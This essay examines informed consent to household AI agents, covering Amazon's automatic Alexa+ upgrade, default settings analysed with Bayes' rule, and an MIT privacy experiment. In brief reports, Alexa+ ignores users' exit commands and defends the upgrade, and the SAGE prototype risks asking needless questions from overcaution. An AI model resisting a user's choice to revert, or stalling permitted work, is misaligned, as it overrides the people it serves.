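# Default acceptance and informed consent to AI agents in the home

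## What consent to a household AI agent requires

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. The agent uses the model to plan steps and carries them out with tools such as a calendar, camera, door lock or payment account. A household agent is an AI agent with access to a home's devices, accounts or sensors. One example is Alexa+, which Amazon (2025) says can find an oven repairer online, arrange the visit and report back, with "no need to supervise or intervene".

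Household agents can hear conversations, see who is at the door, spend money and deal with outside firms in someone's name. A human helper would need permission for all of that. Companies that offer agents get permission of a kind when somebody accepts the terms, presses a button or leaves a default setting unchanged. People disagree about how much this permission means. It may be an agreement like any other between adults, who can switch the agent off if they dislike it, or it may show little more than that somebody took the easiest way past a screen.

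### From commands to goals

The law firm Slaughter and May notes that no law yet defines agentic AI. It reports a working definition from Britain's data protection regulator, which covers systems that combine language models with other tools and can probably plan, reason, take actions and learn. *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from the American think tank New America, lists the parts of an agent. A model interprets language, and an "orchestrator" plans and orders the steps. The agent reaches its tools through APIs, which let one program operate another. It also has a memory that lasts between sessions and credentials that log it in to outside services. The credentials matter most here because they let the agent act inside a person's accounts.

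A conventional voice assistant is simpler and matches what it hears against prepared instructions. According to *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), "Turn on the living room lights at 6 p.m." fits such a template, but "Make the living room bright after sunset" tends to fail. Some homes use both kinds of software. In Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling household devices, the fixed-command assistant receives each request first and can handle "Turn on the kitchen light" alone. If the owner has set up a language model, a remark like "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" can be passed to it (Home Assistant, *Building the AI-powered local smart home*, 2025).

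The speaker of the first sentence authorizes a specific act and will notice at once if the wrong light comes on. The second sentence is only a complaint, so the software has to choose what to do. Some agents act without even a complaint. *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI* (Chandra and Navneet, 2025) surveys household automation and describes a shift from systems that wait for commands to proactive ones. Its principle that people should decide when to delegate, and should always be able to take the decision back, assumes that they made a decision in the first place.

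### One request, from speech to action

Suppose someone says "Make the bedroom ready for sleep." Yu and colleagues use this request to explain IoTGPT, a prototype agent that they ran on Samsung's SmartThings platform. Once software has turned speech into text, the agent works in three stages:

1. The model classifies the request as an immediate command, a standing rule or a question. It fetches the list of devices in the home and breaks the request into subtasks: adjust the air conditioner, set the humidifier, dim the sleep light.
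2. It translates each subtask into commands that the devices accept, with blanks where the person gave no value. For the air conditioner these are "turn on", "set mode to [blank]" and "set temperature to [blank]".
3. It fills the blanks from what it has stored about the person's preferences. Where it has nothing stored, it picks a cautious value and flags it.

The person then sees the whole proposal once and can change a setting or add a subtask, such as music, before the commands go to the devices. Some commands run immediately, while standing rules stay installed and run whenever their conditions are met. The person's corrections also go into the agent's memory and influence later plans.

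The model added the humidifier, which nobody in the bedroom had mentioned, from general knowledge of what people like at night, and the person could object only at the final review. Other designs have no fixed review. *SAGE* (Rivkin, Hogan and colleagues, 2023) describes an early research prototype that handled the request "Put on the game by the dresser" using real devices. The agent searched its record of the user's past interactions, found no favourite team, and asked. It then looked up the television schedule, used photographs to work out which television stood by the dresser, turned it on and changed the channel. The language model chose every step, including asking the question. Designers, however, set how often an agent consults the household. SAGE's designers had noticed that an agent able to ask questions could become over-cautious and ask too many, so they wrote instructions discouraging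 this.

SAGE could also search the user's email and send messages. It needed neither power to find the game, but it had both while it looked. Its authorization, meaning its permission to use data and take actions, was therefore broader than the user's request. Authorization is a technical fact that doesn't depend on whether anyone gave informed consent. According to Home Assistant's developer documentation, for example, the built-in interface gives a language model access only to the devices that the fixed-command assistant can also reach, and to no administrative tasks. The model can open a lock only if it is among those devices, whatever the owner has or has not read.

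*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. Although its participants work on software, the distinction applies fairly easily to household agents too.

### The conditions of informed consent

Informed consent comes from medicine and research on human subjects. A doctor or experimenter has to explain what will happen, and the patient or volunteer may refuse, or agree and later withdraw. Consent to a household agent must likewise be voluntary, based on understanding, given for something specific, and revocable. Legal definitions add details that vary between countries.

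An agreement is voluntary if the person could have refused without undue hardship. Under Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (May 2026), anyone who does not accept the terms may not use Alexa. Most consumer contracts work like this, and a shopper can easily refuse, since nobody has to own a smart speaker. Refusing is harder after the purchase, because a household that objects to new terms already owns the speakers and perhaps runs its lights and heating through them.

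Understanding is harder to define, because the model chooses the agent's steps after the request arrives, so no one can read a list of them in advance. Consent doesn't seem to require such a list, since surgical patients consent to an operation without approving each stitch. But they do know roughly what the surgeon may do and what would be out of bounds. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on AI agents that act inside people's online accounts, sets out the equivalent knowledge for agents: which agent gets access, to which data, for how long, which actions it may take, and which of those actions need a separate confirmation.

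The person also needs to know roughly how often the agent makes mistakes. Amazon states in its terms that Alexa may take "an action different from what you requested", but gives no rate. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark from the appliance maker Midea and four universities, gives some idea of how often such agents fail. It tested thirteen language models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes with up to 135 devices, and counted a device-control task as a success only if the right devices changed and no others did. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 85.2% of tasks when it had to explore the home through its tools. It succeeded on 94% of simple commands but only 64% of standing rules, such as turning on the hallway lights when a sensor detects motion. Newer models have since come out and probably do better. The lower success rate on standing rules is still a problem for consent,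 because these rules run later, when nobody may be watching.

Consent also has to be specific. The ICO, the British data protection regulator, lists a risk that organisations using agentic AI will set their purposes too broadly in order to leave room for open-ended tasks. A purpose such as "help around the house" would cover almost anything. Yet customers want an agent that can handle open-ended tasks, and one that needed every task named in advance would be little different from a voice assistant limited to templates. *Delegation Rights* proposes letting a person authorize one task without authorizing others. New America observes that current systems tend to offer full access or none. Home Assistant lets users choose which devices to expose, which suggests that all-or-nothing access is a design choice, at least for devices in the home, though it may be harder to avoid with outside services.

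Revoking consent takes more than a switch in a menu. Under *Delegation Rights*, withdrawal should cancel the agent's active credentials, stop queued actions and, where the law provides for it, trigger the deletion of data, while leaving the underlying account intact. Even a system that did all this could not recall information the agent had already shared. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, describes an agent that gives the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant keeps the address. If the user withdraws consent halfway through a job, a second agent that has taken over part of the work may carry on with it. The experts thought these scenarios plausible, and the restaurant case could arise from an ordinary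 booking, but the paper does not measure how often either occurs.

### Data, actions and later changes

A person asked to agree to use a household AI agent has at least three things to consider: the data it collects, the actions it takes on their behalf, and the changes the company may later make to the service. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on AI agents that accompany a person over long periods, proposes a finer division, in which consent should specify what an agent may sense, remember, infer, share, recommend and execute.

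A single acceptance of Amazon's Alexa terms covers data collection, purchasing and later changes to the terms. Amazon records voice inputs, shopping history and information from linked services and keeps them in the cloud. Alexa allows purchases by default, using the customer's stored payment and shipping settings, though the customer can require a spoken code or turn voice purchasing off. Amazon may amend any term by posting a new version, which customers accept by continuing to use Alexa. The account holder also agrees on behalf of everyone else who uses Alexa under the account, so it is unclear what a guest or a child has agreed to.

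There are fair reasons to bundle some of this, since an agent can do little without data. *SMH-Bench* includes a request to warm "the rooms I usually use" to last night's temperature, which no system can meet without a record of last night and of the person's habits. But agreeing to the record for that purpose does not settle whether the company may also use it to improve its products, which the person might object to.

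Companies can handle consent to data use separately from consent to actions. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* analyzes an example from outside the home, the agent that OpenAI added to ChatGPT. OpenAI has the user confirm "consequential actions" one at a time. For ordinary consumer accounts, however, the setting that lets OpenAI train its models on the user's data was on by default, and Privacy International argues that it should have been off until the user turned it on. A user could therefore have given real consent to a purchase without meaningfully consenting to the training.

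Agreement to later changes is the weakest of the three, since nobody can understand a feature that does not exist yet. Companies can argue persuasively that security fixes should not need fresh consent, because software needs constant repair and a request for every update would exasperate customers. The argument is much weaker when a speaker that used to set timers gains the ability to hire tradespeople. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar distinction in Indian data protection law, under which using personal data for a new purpose generally requires new consent.

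### Two forms of default acceptance

A default is the setting that applies if a person does nothing. An opt-in feature is off by default, and an opt-out feature is on. An active choice has no preset answer, so the person has to pick one before going on. Voice purchasing on Alexa is opt-out. Home Assistant's AI suggestions are opt-in, and the button for them does not appear until the owner has connected an AI service and then selected it on a settings page.

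Default acceptance is agreement that a company records because a person left a preset unchanged or approved a request by habit. Someone who leaves a preset unchanged may never have seen the question, while someone who approves by habit has seen it so often that they press "allow" without thinking. Jenkins and colleagues trace this habit to cookie banners, the consent notices on websites, and expect the same response if agents ask before every decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly reports that how closely practitioners watched their agents depended on trust, time and fatigue as well as risk.

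The usual remedy for the first form is to ask the user, but asking too often produces the second. This is presumably why IoTGPT gathers everything into one review. Jenkins and colleagues mention an alternative, an agent that learns what its user wants and asks only when it departs from the expected path, but they don't specify how large a departure should prompt a question.

### What an acceptance reveals

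Accepting a feature is evidence of agreement only if people who do not want the feature accept it less often than people who do. If both groups accept it equally often, knowing that someone accepted does not help determine which group they belong to.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. It is easiest to state in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

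**posterior odds = prior odds × P(accept | wants) / P(accept | does not want)**

The prior odds are the odds that a person wants the feature before anyone knows what they clicked, and the posterior odds are those odds afterwards. P(accept | wants) is the share of people who accept among those who want the feature. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A reasonable definition of "wants" is that the person would turn the feature on if someone described it accurately and asked, with no answer preselected.

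In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 households want an agent to be able to buy things and 500 do not, so the prior odds that a household wants the feature are 1 to 1. When households must actively choose, 90% of those who want the feature accept it, and 10% of those who do not want it also accept, through haste or misreading. When the feature is preset to "on", 99% of those who want it leave it on, as do 97% of those who do not.

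| Invented example | Active choice | Preset "on" |
|---|---|---|
| Accept and want it | 450 | 495 |
| Accept and do not want it | 50 | 485 |
| Likelihood ratio | 90/10 = 9 | 99/97 ≈ 1.02 |
| Share of accepters who want it | 90% | 50.5% |

The preset has much higher take-up, 98% against 50%. A company could report that figure truthfully, but it is almost no evidence of what customers want. Knowing that a household kept the feature raises the chance that it wanted the feature only from 50% to 50.5%.

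Under the preset, a refusal is stronger evidence of what a household wants than an acceptance, which is almost no evidence. Only 20 households turn the feature off, 15 that do not want it and 5 that do, so a refusal triples the odds that a household does not want it.

Repeated approvals of a prompt add little evidence of informed consent, because one habit produces them all. If fifty approvals were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.02, together they would multiply the odds that the user gave informed consent by about 2.7. Since they are not independent, the fiftieth approval adds hardly anything to the first.

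The ratio also applies to only one feature at a time. A person who wants voice control of the lights but dislikes voice purchasing will accept the same terms as a neighbour who wants both, so acceptance of the bundle may be good evidence that people want the lighting control and almost no evidence that they want the purchasing. A high ratio means that the choice tracks what people want, but it isn't enough for informed consent, because they may have agreed under pressure or be unable to revoke their agreement.

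Defaults can still be appropriate. Home Assistant sends simple commands to the fixed-command assistant first because it replies faster, and requiring a formal consent procedure for that would be strange. If surveys showed that 95% of households wanted a feature, a preset "on" would suit nearly all of them. However, the surveys would be the grounds for saying so, since with a ratio of 1.02 the acceptances would raise the figure only from 95% to 95.1%.

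It is equally a mistake to read an uninformative acceptance as a hidden refusal. A ratio close to 1 barely changes the odds. In the invented example, households that kept the preset are about as likely to want the feature as households in general, and some may be delighted with it. Finding out which households want it takes other evidence, such as an active choice they are asked to make later or how they use the feature. Someone who asks the speaker every week to reorder coffee has shown a wish to buy by voice, whatever the default setting was.

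## Amazon's automatic upgrade to Alexa+

Within a year, Amazon twice changed how Alexa works in people's homes without waiting for their agreement. In March 2025 it withdrew a setting that kept voice recordings on the speaker. Around the end of December 2025 it began replacing the original Alexa with Alexa+ on devices belonging to members of Prime, its paid membership scheme. Members could switch back afterwards, but Amazon's notice of the change gave them no way to decline beforehand.

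### The end of "Do Not Send Voice Recordings"

An Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, waits for a wake word such as "Alexa" and then normally sends a recording of the request to Amazon's servers. According to SlashGear's *Amazon Skips The Cloud With Local Alexa Processing*, a new chip in 2021 let certain models recognize commands on their own, so the audio could stay in the house if owners opted in.

By 2025 the option still worked on only three models, and only for American customers whose devices were set to English, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*. (Reports differ on whether one of the three was the Echo or the smaller Echo Dot.) On March 14, 2025, Amazon emailed the people who used the setting, and it ended the setting on March 28. Amazon apparently notified nobody else, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send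 everything you tell it to Amazon*, so owners who had never found the setting got no warning that it was ending.

Amazon automatically moved these customers to another setting, "Don't save recordings", under which it receives each recording and deletes it after processing. This was the most private option left, so people who ignored the email still got a cautious default, but they lost voice ID, which tells members of a household apart. Nobody could keep the old setting on, but customers could avoid the new one by switching the old one off before the deadline, as Tom's Guide's *Amazon is removing this privacy feature from its Echo smart speakers* explains.

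If recordings are sent to Amazon but not saved, owners have to trust the company to delete them, which they don't have to do if the recordings are never sent. Some owners had reason to hesitate. *Amazon Is Ending an Important Privacy Feature for Alexa Echo Devices* (Shibu, 2025) notes that Amazon agreed in 2023 to pay $25 million to settle a federal case about children's voice data. The government had accused it of failing to delete transcripts of children's conversations even after parents tried to remove them. Under "Don't save recordings", Amazon still keeps the text of each request for 30 days after the last exchange in a conversation, according to its *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*.

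Amazon explained that its new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". This is true of those features. In WashU's *How Alexa is listening*, an expert at the university agrees that Echo devices can't run large AI models, though he adds that other designs, such as Apple's, send data off the device more selectively. But people using the setting already had speakers that could handle their commands locally, and they lost that ability whether or not they wanted Alexa+.

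Simple requests still don't require the cloud. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describes Local Voice Control, which lets some Echo devices operate lights, plugs and switches while the internet is down. When the connection returns, the device sends the recording to the cloud anyway. Amazon's stronger argument is probably cost, since it would have had to maintain a separate speech-processing system for very few people.

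### Reading the 0.03% figure

Amazon said that fewer than 0.03% of customers used the withdrawn setting. That figure is a reasonable measure of how many people would lose something they were using. Shibu reports that Amazon had sold more than half a billion Alexa devices by May 2023. If each device had belonged to a different customer, 0.03% would have been about 150,000 people, but the true number was probably lower because many households own several devices. A company can sensibly decide not to maintain software for so small a group.

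However, the 0.03% figure is almost useless as a measure of how many people wanted their recordings kept at home, because most Alexa customers couldn't have used the setting. Suppose that "customers" means everyone with Alexa, and that one in a hundred of them owned an eligible model in the right country and language. Then 0.03% of all customers would be 3% of those who could use the setting. If only one in a thousand was eligible, it would be 30%. Amazon's statement did not include the number of eligible customers, so there is no way to tell which is closer.

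Eligible owners also had to learn that the setting existed and then turn it on. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 eligible owners would have chosen local processing if someone had explained it and asked, but only 100 owners, all from that 3,000, found the setting and turned it on. Usage would be 1%, even though 30% would have chosen local processing. Of the 9,900 owners who left the setting off, 2,900, or 29.3%, would have chosen it, so Amazon could infer almost nothing about an owner's preference from the setting being off.

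The numbers are invented, and the real share of interested owners could have been tiny. Amazon could have asked them to find out. It did know that the customers using the setting had made the effort to turn it on, which is about as clear a preference as a settings menu can record, and it overrode their choice.

### From invitation to automatic upgrade

Alexa+ began as a service that customers requested. Amazon opened an Early Access program in March 2025 and let customers in gradually, though buyers of its latest Echo devices received access automatically, according to Consumer Reports. Amazon (2026) wrote in its general release announcement that millions had quickly asked for access and that tens of millions eventually joined. The requests are decent evidence that those customers wanted to try Alexa+. The larger total is harder to interpret because Amazon published it in February 2026, more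 than a month after the automatic upgrades began, and didn't separate volunteers from everyone else.

On December 30, PiunikaWeb (2025) published the earliest dated report of the automatic upgrade. It speculated that Amazon acted because too few people had opted in. VICE's *Amazon Is Annoying Its User Base With Automatic Alexa+ Updates* (2026) reproduces the notice, in which Amazon promised Prime members a "new, conversational, and more delightful experience" on all devices registered to the account. Amazon said the upgrade would take a few minutes and "won't require any action from you". Afterwards, customers could return to the original Alexa by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+".

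In the notice, Amazon accurately disclosed that an upgrade was coming and how to reverse it, but described Alexa+ mainly as more pleasant to talk to. Someone deciding whether to accept an AI agent needs to know what it can do. By the general release, Alexa+ could order takeout, reserve a table, book a ride and arrange home repairs. It could also add dates from an emailed school schedule to the family calendar and, when paired with Amazon's Ring cameras, alert the household to unusual patterns.

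Amazon's upgrade notice did not include a "no thanks" button. Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) and TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members* reported that members could not opt out in advance. Some people seem to have missed the notice. Ticong's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* (2026) describes Reddit users who discovered the change only when Alexa began to sound or behave differently.

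Amazon didn't upgrade everyone automatically. Ticong writes that "some" Prime members were upgraded, and in February 9to5Mac told readers that Amazon would not force them to upgrade if they didn't request it. The two reports could both be accurate, but for different accounts. According to Amazon's *Activate and Set Up Alexa+*, people who join Prime through Alexa get the agent automatically, while those who join through other Amazon services have to activate it themselves. The number of households Amazon upgraded without a request is not public.

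Thurrott's *Amazon Starts Pushing Alexa+ to Prime Members with Echo Devices* notes that the upgrade preserved existing settings and preferences. This was convenient, and it protected anyone who had already turned voice purchasing off. But purchasing was on by default, so a household that had never looked at the setting now had an agent with access to its payment card. Any consent that household had given was for an assistant that could do much less.

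Joining Alexa+ also turns on Follow Up Mode, which lets people make a further request without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that the device may sometimes mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request, although a light shows when it is recording. Amazon may also share more information with the outside developers whose services run on Alexa. In Amazon's example, a customer asks a music service for a holiday playlist, and Alexa passes along details from earlier conversations about snorkeling gear and beach destinations. The customer might well like the playlist, but few would guess from the upgrade notice that Alexa might share such details.

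### What reverting costs

In Amazon's favour, users could leave Alexa+ with a spoken command, which is much easier than searching through menus. Amazon's *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription* adds that other household members can deactivate Alexa+ without affecting the main account holder's subscription. Alexa+ was also free to Prime members, while others had to pay $19.99 a month for the full version. Somebody who tried it for a week and disliked it lost little money or time.

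Ticong, however, reports complaints that Alexa+ ignored the command or failed to switch back after several attempts, and a handful of users said the assistant responded by defending the upgrade. Android Authority mentions one person who was "flooded with ads" after reverting and returned to Alexa+ to escape them. These accounts come from posts by annoyed customers, and nobody has published a count of how often either problem occurred.

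Even when the command works, it restores only part of the customer's earlier setup. The original Alexa comes back with Follow Up Mode turned on, and the customer has to switch that off separately. The limited free version of Alexa+ stays in the Alexa app and on the web because Amazon provides no way to deactivate it. Outside developers may keep information that Alexa has already passed to them. The original Alexa now sends recordings to the cloud too, so customers who had used "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" could not return to the setup they had a year earlier.

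Staying with Alexa+ also had a drawback. During Early Access, it offered only some of the original Alexa's functions, which Amazon chose by how much people used them, according to Thurrott. One customer quoted by TechRadar complained that Alexa+ could no longer read Kindle books aloud. Choosing by usage keeps most people happy but, like the 0.03% figure, can overlook a small number of people who rely heavily on a function.

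Amazon has reported "very low single-digit downgrade rates", according to an undated summary by the news aggregator Particle News. The source is weak, and even an accurate figure would not distinguish households that like Alexa+ from those that never noticed they could downgrade.

How customers use the agent is better evidence of what they want. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in April 2026 that Alexa+ customers talk to the assistant twice as much as before, complete three times more purchases on their devices and use smart home functions 50% more, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Turns Alexa Into Its Next Storefront*. So some customers do want an agent that buys things. It's unclear from these averages how many do, because a minority of enthusiasts could account for much of the increase, and the early volunteers were presumably keener than the people Amazon upgraded later.

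### What Amazon added in 2026

On December 23, 2025, a week before the first report of automatic upgrades, Amazon announced that Alexa+ would gain hotel bookings through Expedia, home services through Yelp and Angi, and beauty appointments through Square. PPC Land reported that all four integrations would arrive during 2026. Members whose speakers were upgraded that winter therefore received an agent that Amazon already planned to expand.

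Amazon expanded Alexa+'s shopping functions in May. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) describes Auto-Buy, which purchases a product once it falls to a target price, and Scheduled Actions, which can put items in a cart for the customer to review before checkout. In July, Amazon introduced Amazon Wallet, which lets customers pay outside businesses by voice with the payment method already saved in their Amazon account. Amazon (2026) presented it to developers as a "frictionless checkout option" for event tickets, restaurant reservations and other services. In October, *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026) reported that the travel company eDreams ODIGEO would add flights, hotels, package holidays, rail and car rental within weeks.

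Amazon repeated the automatic upgrade on televisions. By August 2026 it was moving every American customer with a compatible Fire TV device to Alexa+, with or without Prime. Three months earlier, Amazon had told people without Prime on its help page that there was no free Alexa+ on Fire TV. Now it told them, "Just use your Fire TV as you normally would," and required no other step to accept the upgrade. The television could now send commands to a paired smart lock.

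There is no sign that Amazon asked existing customers to agree again before it made any of these additions available. Its terms don't require it to, and they let Amazon change any part of Alexa at any time without notice. Customers don't always have to enable an outside service themselves. If a request doesn't name one, Alexa may send the request to several, then enable and launch the one it rates best. Amazon advertises this to developers as "intelligent discovery", in which Alexa brings up a service when customers need it.

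Amazon adds the new abilities without asking customers, but asks them when they try to use those abilities. Auto-Buy works only if the customer enables it and sets the price. Under the Alexa terms, Amazon shares payment information with an outside seller's payment processor only with the customer's permission. It also needs permission to share the name and address required to complete an order.

This arrangement is defensible, because adding flight booking barely affects a household that never asks for a flight, and asking about every new partner would encourage people to approve out of habit. It works less well in a shared home, where the person who asks for the flight may not be the person whose card is on file. The terms also do not specify whether a customer gives permission to share payment details once or for each purchase, which matters a lot if the checkout is meant to be frictionless.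 Turning off voice purchasing may not block every purchase, because the setting may not apply when someone gives card details directly to an outside service.

### Bee, where Amazon chose an opt-in

Amazon has taken a different approach with Bee, a start-up it bought in 2025 that makes wearable AI devices. On October 15, 2026, Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon’s new AI devices can listen to conversations* that Bee would turn products people mention in everyday conversation into shopping suggestions on Amazon's website, but only for users who opt in and subscribe to a paid service, Bee Pro. Amazon announced a connection between Bee and Alexa+ at the same time.

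Someone who pays for a subscription and then turns on Bee's feature almost certainly wants it. That feature only suggests purchases, but Amazon upgraded many speakers to Alexa+, which can make purchases, without their owners asking. If opt-in requirements were based on the risk of an unwanted action, Amazon would have had more reason to require one for Alexa+ than for Bee's feature.

The difference makes more sense as a judgment about how sensitive the data is. A device that picks shopping ideas out of private conversation is likely to alarm people more than a speaker with a wake word does, so an opt-in is sensible, although the wearer's opt-in does nothing for the other person in the conversation. Still, Bee shows that Amazon is willing to ask first when it considers a feature sensitive enough. It could easily have done the same with Alexa+. The upgrade notice appeared on the Echo itself,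 and "Alexa, upgrade" was already a working command, so Amazon could have ended the notice by inviting people to say it. Fewer households would have switched, but Amazon would have known that those who did had chosen to.

### Legal remedies up to December 2026

News coverage up to early December 2026 shows no lawsuit or regulatory action over the automatic upgrade itself. Levine (2025), in *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit*, reports that an older case about Alexa voiceprints was heading for mediation in late October, but that case concerns the collection of biometric data in Illinois. The lack of regulatory action doesn't mean the upgrade was lawful everywhere Amazon offered it.

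On August 14, 2026, Amazon made it harder for American customers to sue. Its general Conditions of Use, which also govern disputes about Alexa, now require arbitration for almost all claims and ban class actions. TechSpot's *Amazon makes it harder for customers to sue* (2026) reports that Amazon emailed customers about the change on the day it took effect, and that continuing to use any Amazon service counts as accepting it. Lawsuits filed before that date are unaffected, and customers can still go to small claims court. Amazon describes arbitration as a fast and cost-effective way to resolve complaints.

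Arbitration may work for someone with a sizeable individual loss, but an unwanted upgrade costs each household very little, and few people would go through arbitration alone over a change to their speaker. Amazon dropped an earlier arbitration requirement in 2021, after about 75,000 customers filed individual claims that Alexa had recorded them without consent, which left the company facing millions of dollars in initial fees. Under the new arbitration rules, if 25 or more people bring similar claims within six months, Amazon will have them resolved in batches. Customers can still try to file a class action, but Amazon can then ask the court to enforce the new agreement, and judges have generally upheld such clauses.

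## The MIT digital wallet experiment and the privacy paradox

People often say they care about privacy and then give their data away for very little. Researchers call this gap the privacy paradox. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) traces the name to a 2007 article on consumer behaviour. VoxChina's *The Data Privacy Paradox of Alipay Users* notes that commentators often use the gap to argue that privacy concerns aren't credible. On that view, a household that keeps Alexa+ has agreed to it, even if its members tell pollsters that smart speakers worry them.

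Two field experiments, one with students and one with shoppers, help test how well people's choices about privacy reflect their preferences. Neither took place in a home or involved an AI agent.

### The MIT experiment

In autumn 2014 the MIT Bitcoin Club, using money from alumni, offered $100 in bitcoin to each of the university's 4,494 undergraduates. The club wanted to get the currency into use on campus, not to study privacy. To receive the bitcoin, students had to sign up for a digital wallet, software for storing and spending it, and 3,108 did. Signing up involved several choices about privacy, and *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) compares those choices with what the students said about privacy.

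Before choosing a wallet, students rated from 1 to 5 how much they cared whether their peers, the wallet company and the government could each track their transactions. The researchers then classed each student's concern about each party as high or low. Concern about peers was high for 38% of students, about the company for 55% and about the government for 42%. The researchers counted students who skipped a question as highly concerned, because skipping it might reflect a wish for privacy. Moving these students to the low group or excluding them did not change the results.

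### Pizza for friends' email addresses

At sign-up, the researchers asked students for the email addresses of five friends. They also asked a random half of the students to name three friends with whom they would like to share a free pizza. The researchers counted a student as protecting friends' privacy if every address the student gave was invalid, which they could check against MIT's online directory.

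Among the 1,543 students who saw both requests, about 82 (5.3%) gave only invalid addresses when they weren't offered pizza, compared with about 38 (2.5%) when they were. Students with high privacy concerns responded to the offer much as everyone else did.

The percentage makes the pizza's effect seem larger than it was. About 95% of these students gave at least one real email address without any reward, so the pizza can explain only a small part of the disclosure. The two requests also differed in purpose. The first asked students to name friends whose bitcoin addresses they wanted to know, while the second asked for friends they wanted to share the pizza with, which gave them a good reason to provide correct email addresses.

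The decision also put the friends' privacy at risk more than the student's own. Something similar happens when one person installs a household agent and accepts its terms for everyone who lives in or visits the home.

### The order of the wallets

Students chose from four wallets listed in random order. No wallet was private in every respect. "Bank-like" wallets such as Coinbase pooled their customers' transactions, so the public could not easily follow them, but the company could see everything and the government might get access through it. Electrum, an open-source wallet, did not rely on a company and was harder for the government to track, but it recorded every transaction on bitcoin's public ledger under a pseudonym, which a determined investigator could sometimes link to a person.

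Overall, 71% of students chose a bank-like wallet and 9% chose Electrum. When a bank-like wallet was listed first, 78% chose one, compared with 65% when one was listed lower. Electrum's share was 12% when it was listed first and 8% when it was not.

The regression estimates also show how the effect of list order compares with that of stated concern. For each party, the table gives the share of students who chose a wallet offering the most privacy from that party.

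| Privacy from | Such a wallet first, low concern | Such a wallet first, high concern | Lower in list, low concern | Lower in list, high concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers and the public | 78% | 77% | 64% | 66% |
| The wallet company | 30% | 28% | 16% | 15% |
| The government | 12% | 12% | 7% | 9% |

For privacy from the public and from the wallet company, list order changed the share of students who chose a protective wallet by 11 to 14 percentage points, while stated concern changed it by no more than two. Students who said they cared a lot about tracking by the wallet company were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose a wallet that prevented it. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, so a student's choice of wallet was almost no evidence of their stated concern. The only notable gap in the expected direction, 9% against 7% for privacy from the government, is small enough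 that it may be due to chance.

A student who chose a wallet that didn't match their privacy ratings may not have made a mistake. Somebody who rated all three kinds of privacy highly could not have them all, and bank-like wallets were more convenient because they had a mobile app and easily converted bitcoin into dollars. But convenience cannot explain the effect of list order, since a wallet works the same way wherever it appears in the list.

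Half the students also saw a comparison of the wallets' strengths and weaknesses, including their privacy, security and ease of conversion into dollars. The comparison reduced the effect of list order from about 18 points to about 8 for privacy from the public and from the wallet company, but did not reduce it for privacy from the government.

However, the comparison sometimes made students less protective. When a wallet that kept data from the company was listed first, 38% of students who didn't see the comparison chose a wallet of that kind, compared with 19% of those who did see it. A plausible explanation is that the comparison also showed students the conveniences of the bank-like wallets.

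### Reassuring text about encryption

Students could use PGP, an encryption program, to protect the message that gave the organisers their new wallet address. A randomly chosen half also read that PGP shields messages from "the prying eyes of everyone from governments to Internet service providers". PGP did protect the message in this way, but it did not hide what students later did with their bitcoin.

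The text seems to have made the students who didn't abandon bitcoin less careful, although the researchers expected the opposite. The share who used "mixing", a technique that makes transactions harder for the public to trace, fell from 2.3% to 1.2%. Among users of bank-like wallets, the share who avoided linking the wallet to a bank account fell from 88% to 85%. The share who withheld their phone number and home address fell from 69% to 66%, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a group that size.

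Even the first two results are statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level, and Athey and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Still, it points to a risk worth checking for in homes. A company might truthfully tell a household that its camera footage is encrypted, and the household might then worry less about employees or partner firms seeing it, even though that encryption may not stop them.

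### What changed between 2017 and 2026

The 2017 paper's subtitle, "Small Money, Small Costs, Small Talk", has one phrase for each of the three results. *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *MIS Quarterly*, adds Alex Moehring as a fourth author, and its title emphasizes how the options were arranged. Its abstract still mentions small incentives, but a summary on MIT's website lists only two primary findings, the list order and the reassuring text. Dropping the pizza from the main findings makes sense, given how much the two requests differed. But in the 2017 analysis, the evidence on the reassuring text was statistically weaker than the evidence on the pizza.

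The 2026 abstract is also more pessimistic about information than the 2017 paper. The 2017 paper reports that the wallet comparison partly offset the effect of list order, while the 2026 abstract reports that more information does not reduce people's tendency to go against their stated preferences. Both can be true, because a student who reads a comparison may pay less attention to the order of the list and still choose convenience over privacy.

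The 2017 paper offered policymakers two opposite interpretations. People may need protection from their own choices, or surveys may exaggerate how much people care about privacy. The 2026 abstract concludes that "notice and choice", in which companies disclose their practices and leave people to decide, is unlikely to be effective.

### Gift cards in a shopping mall

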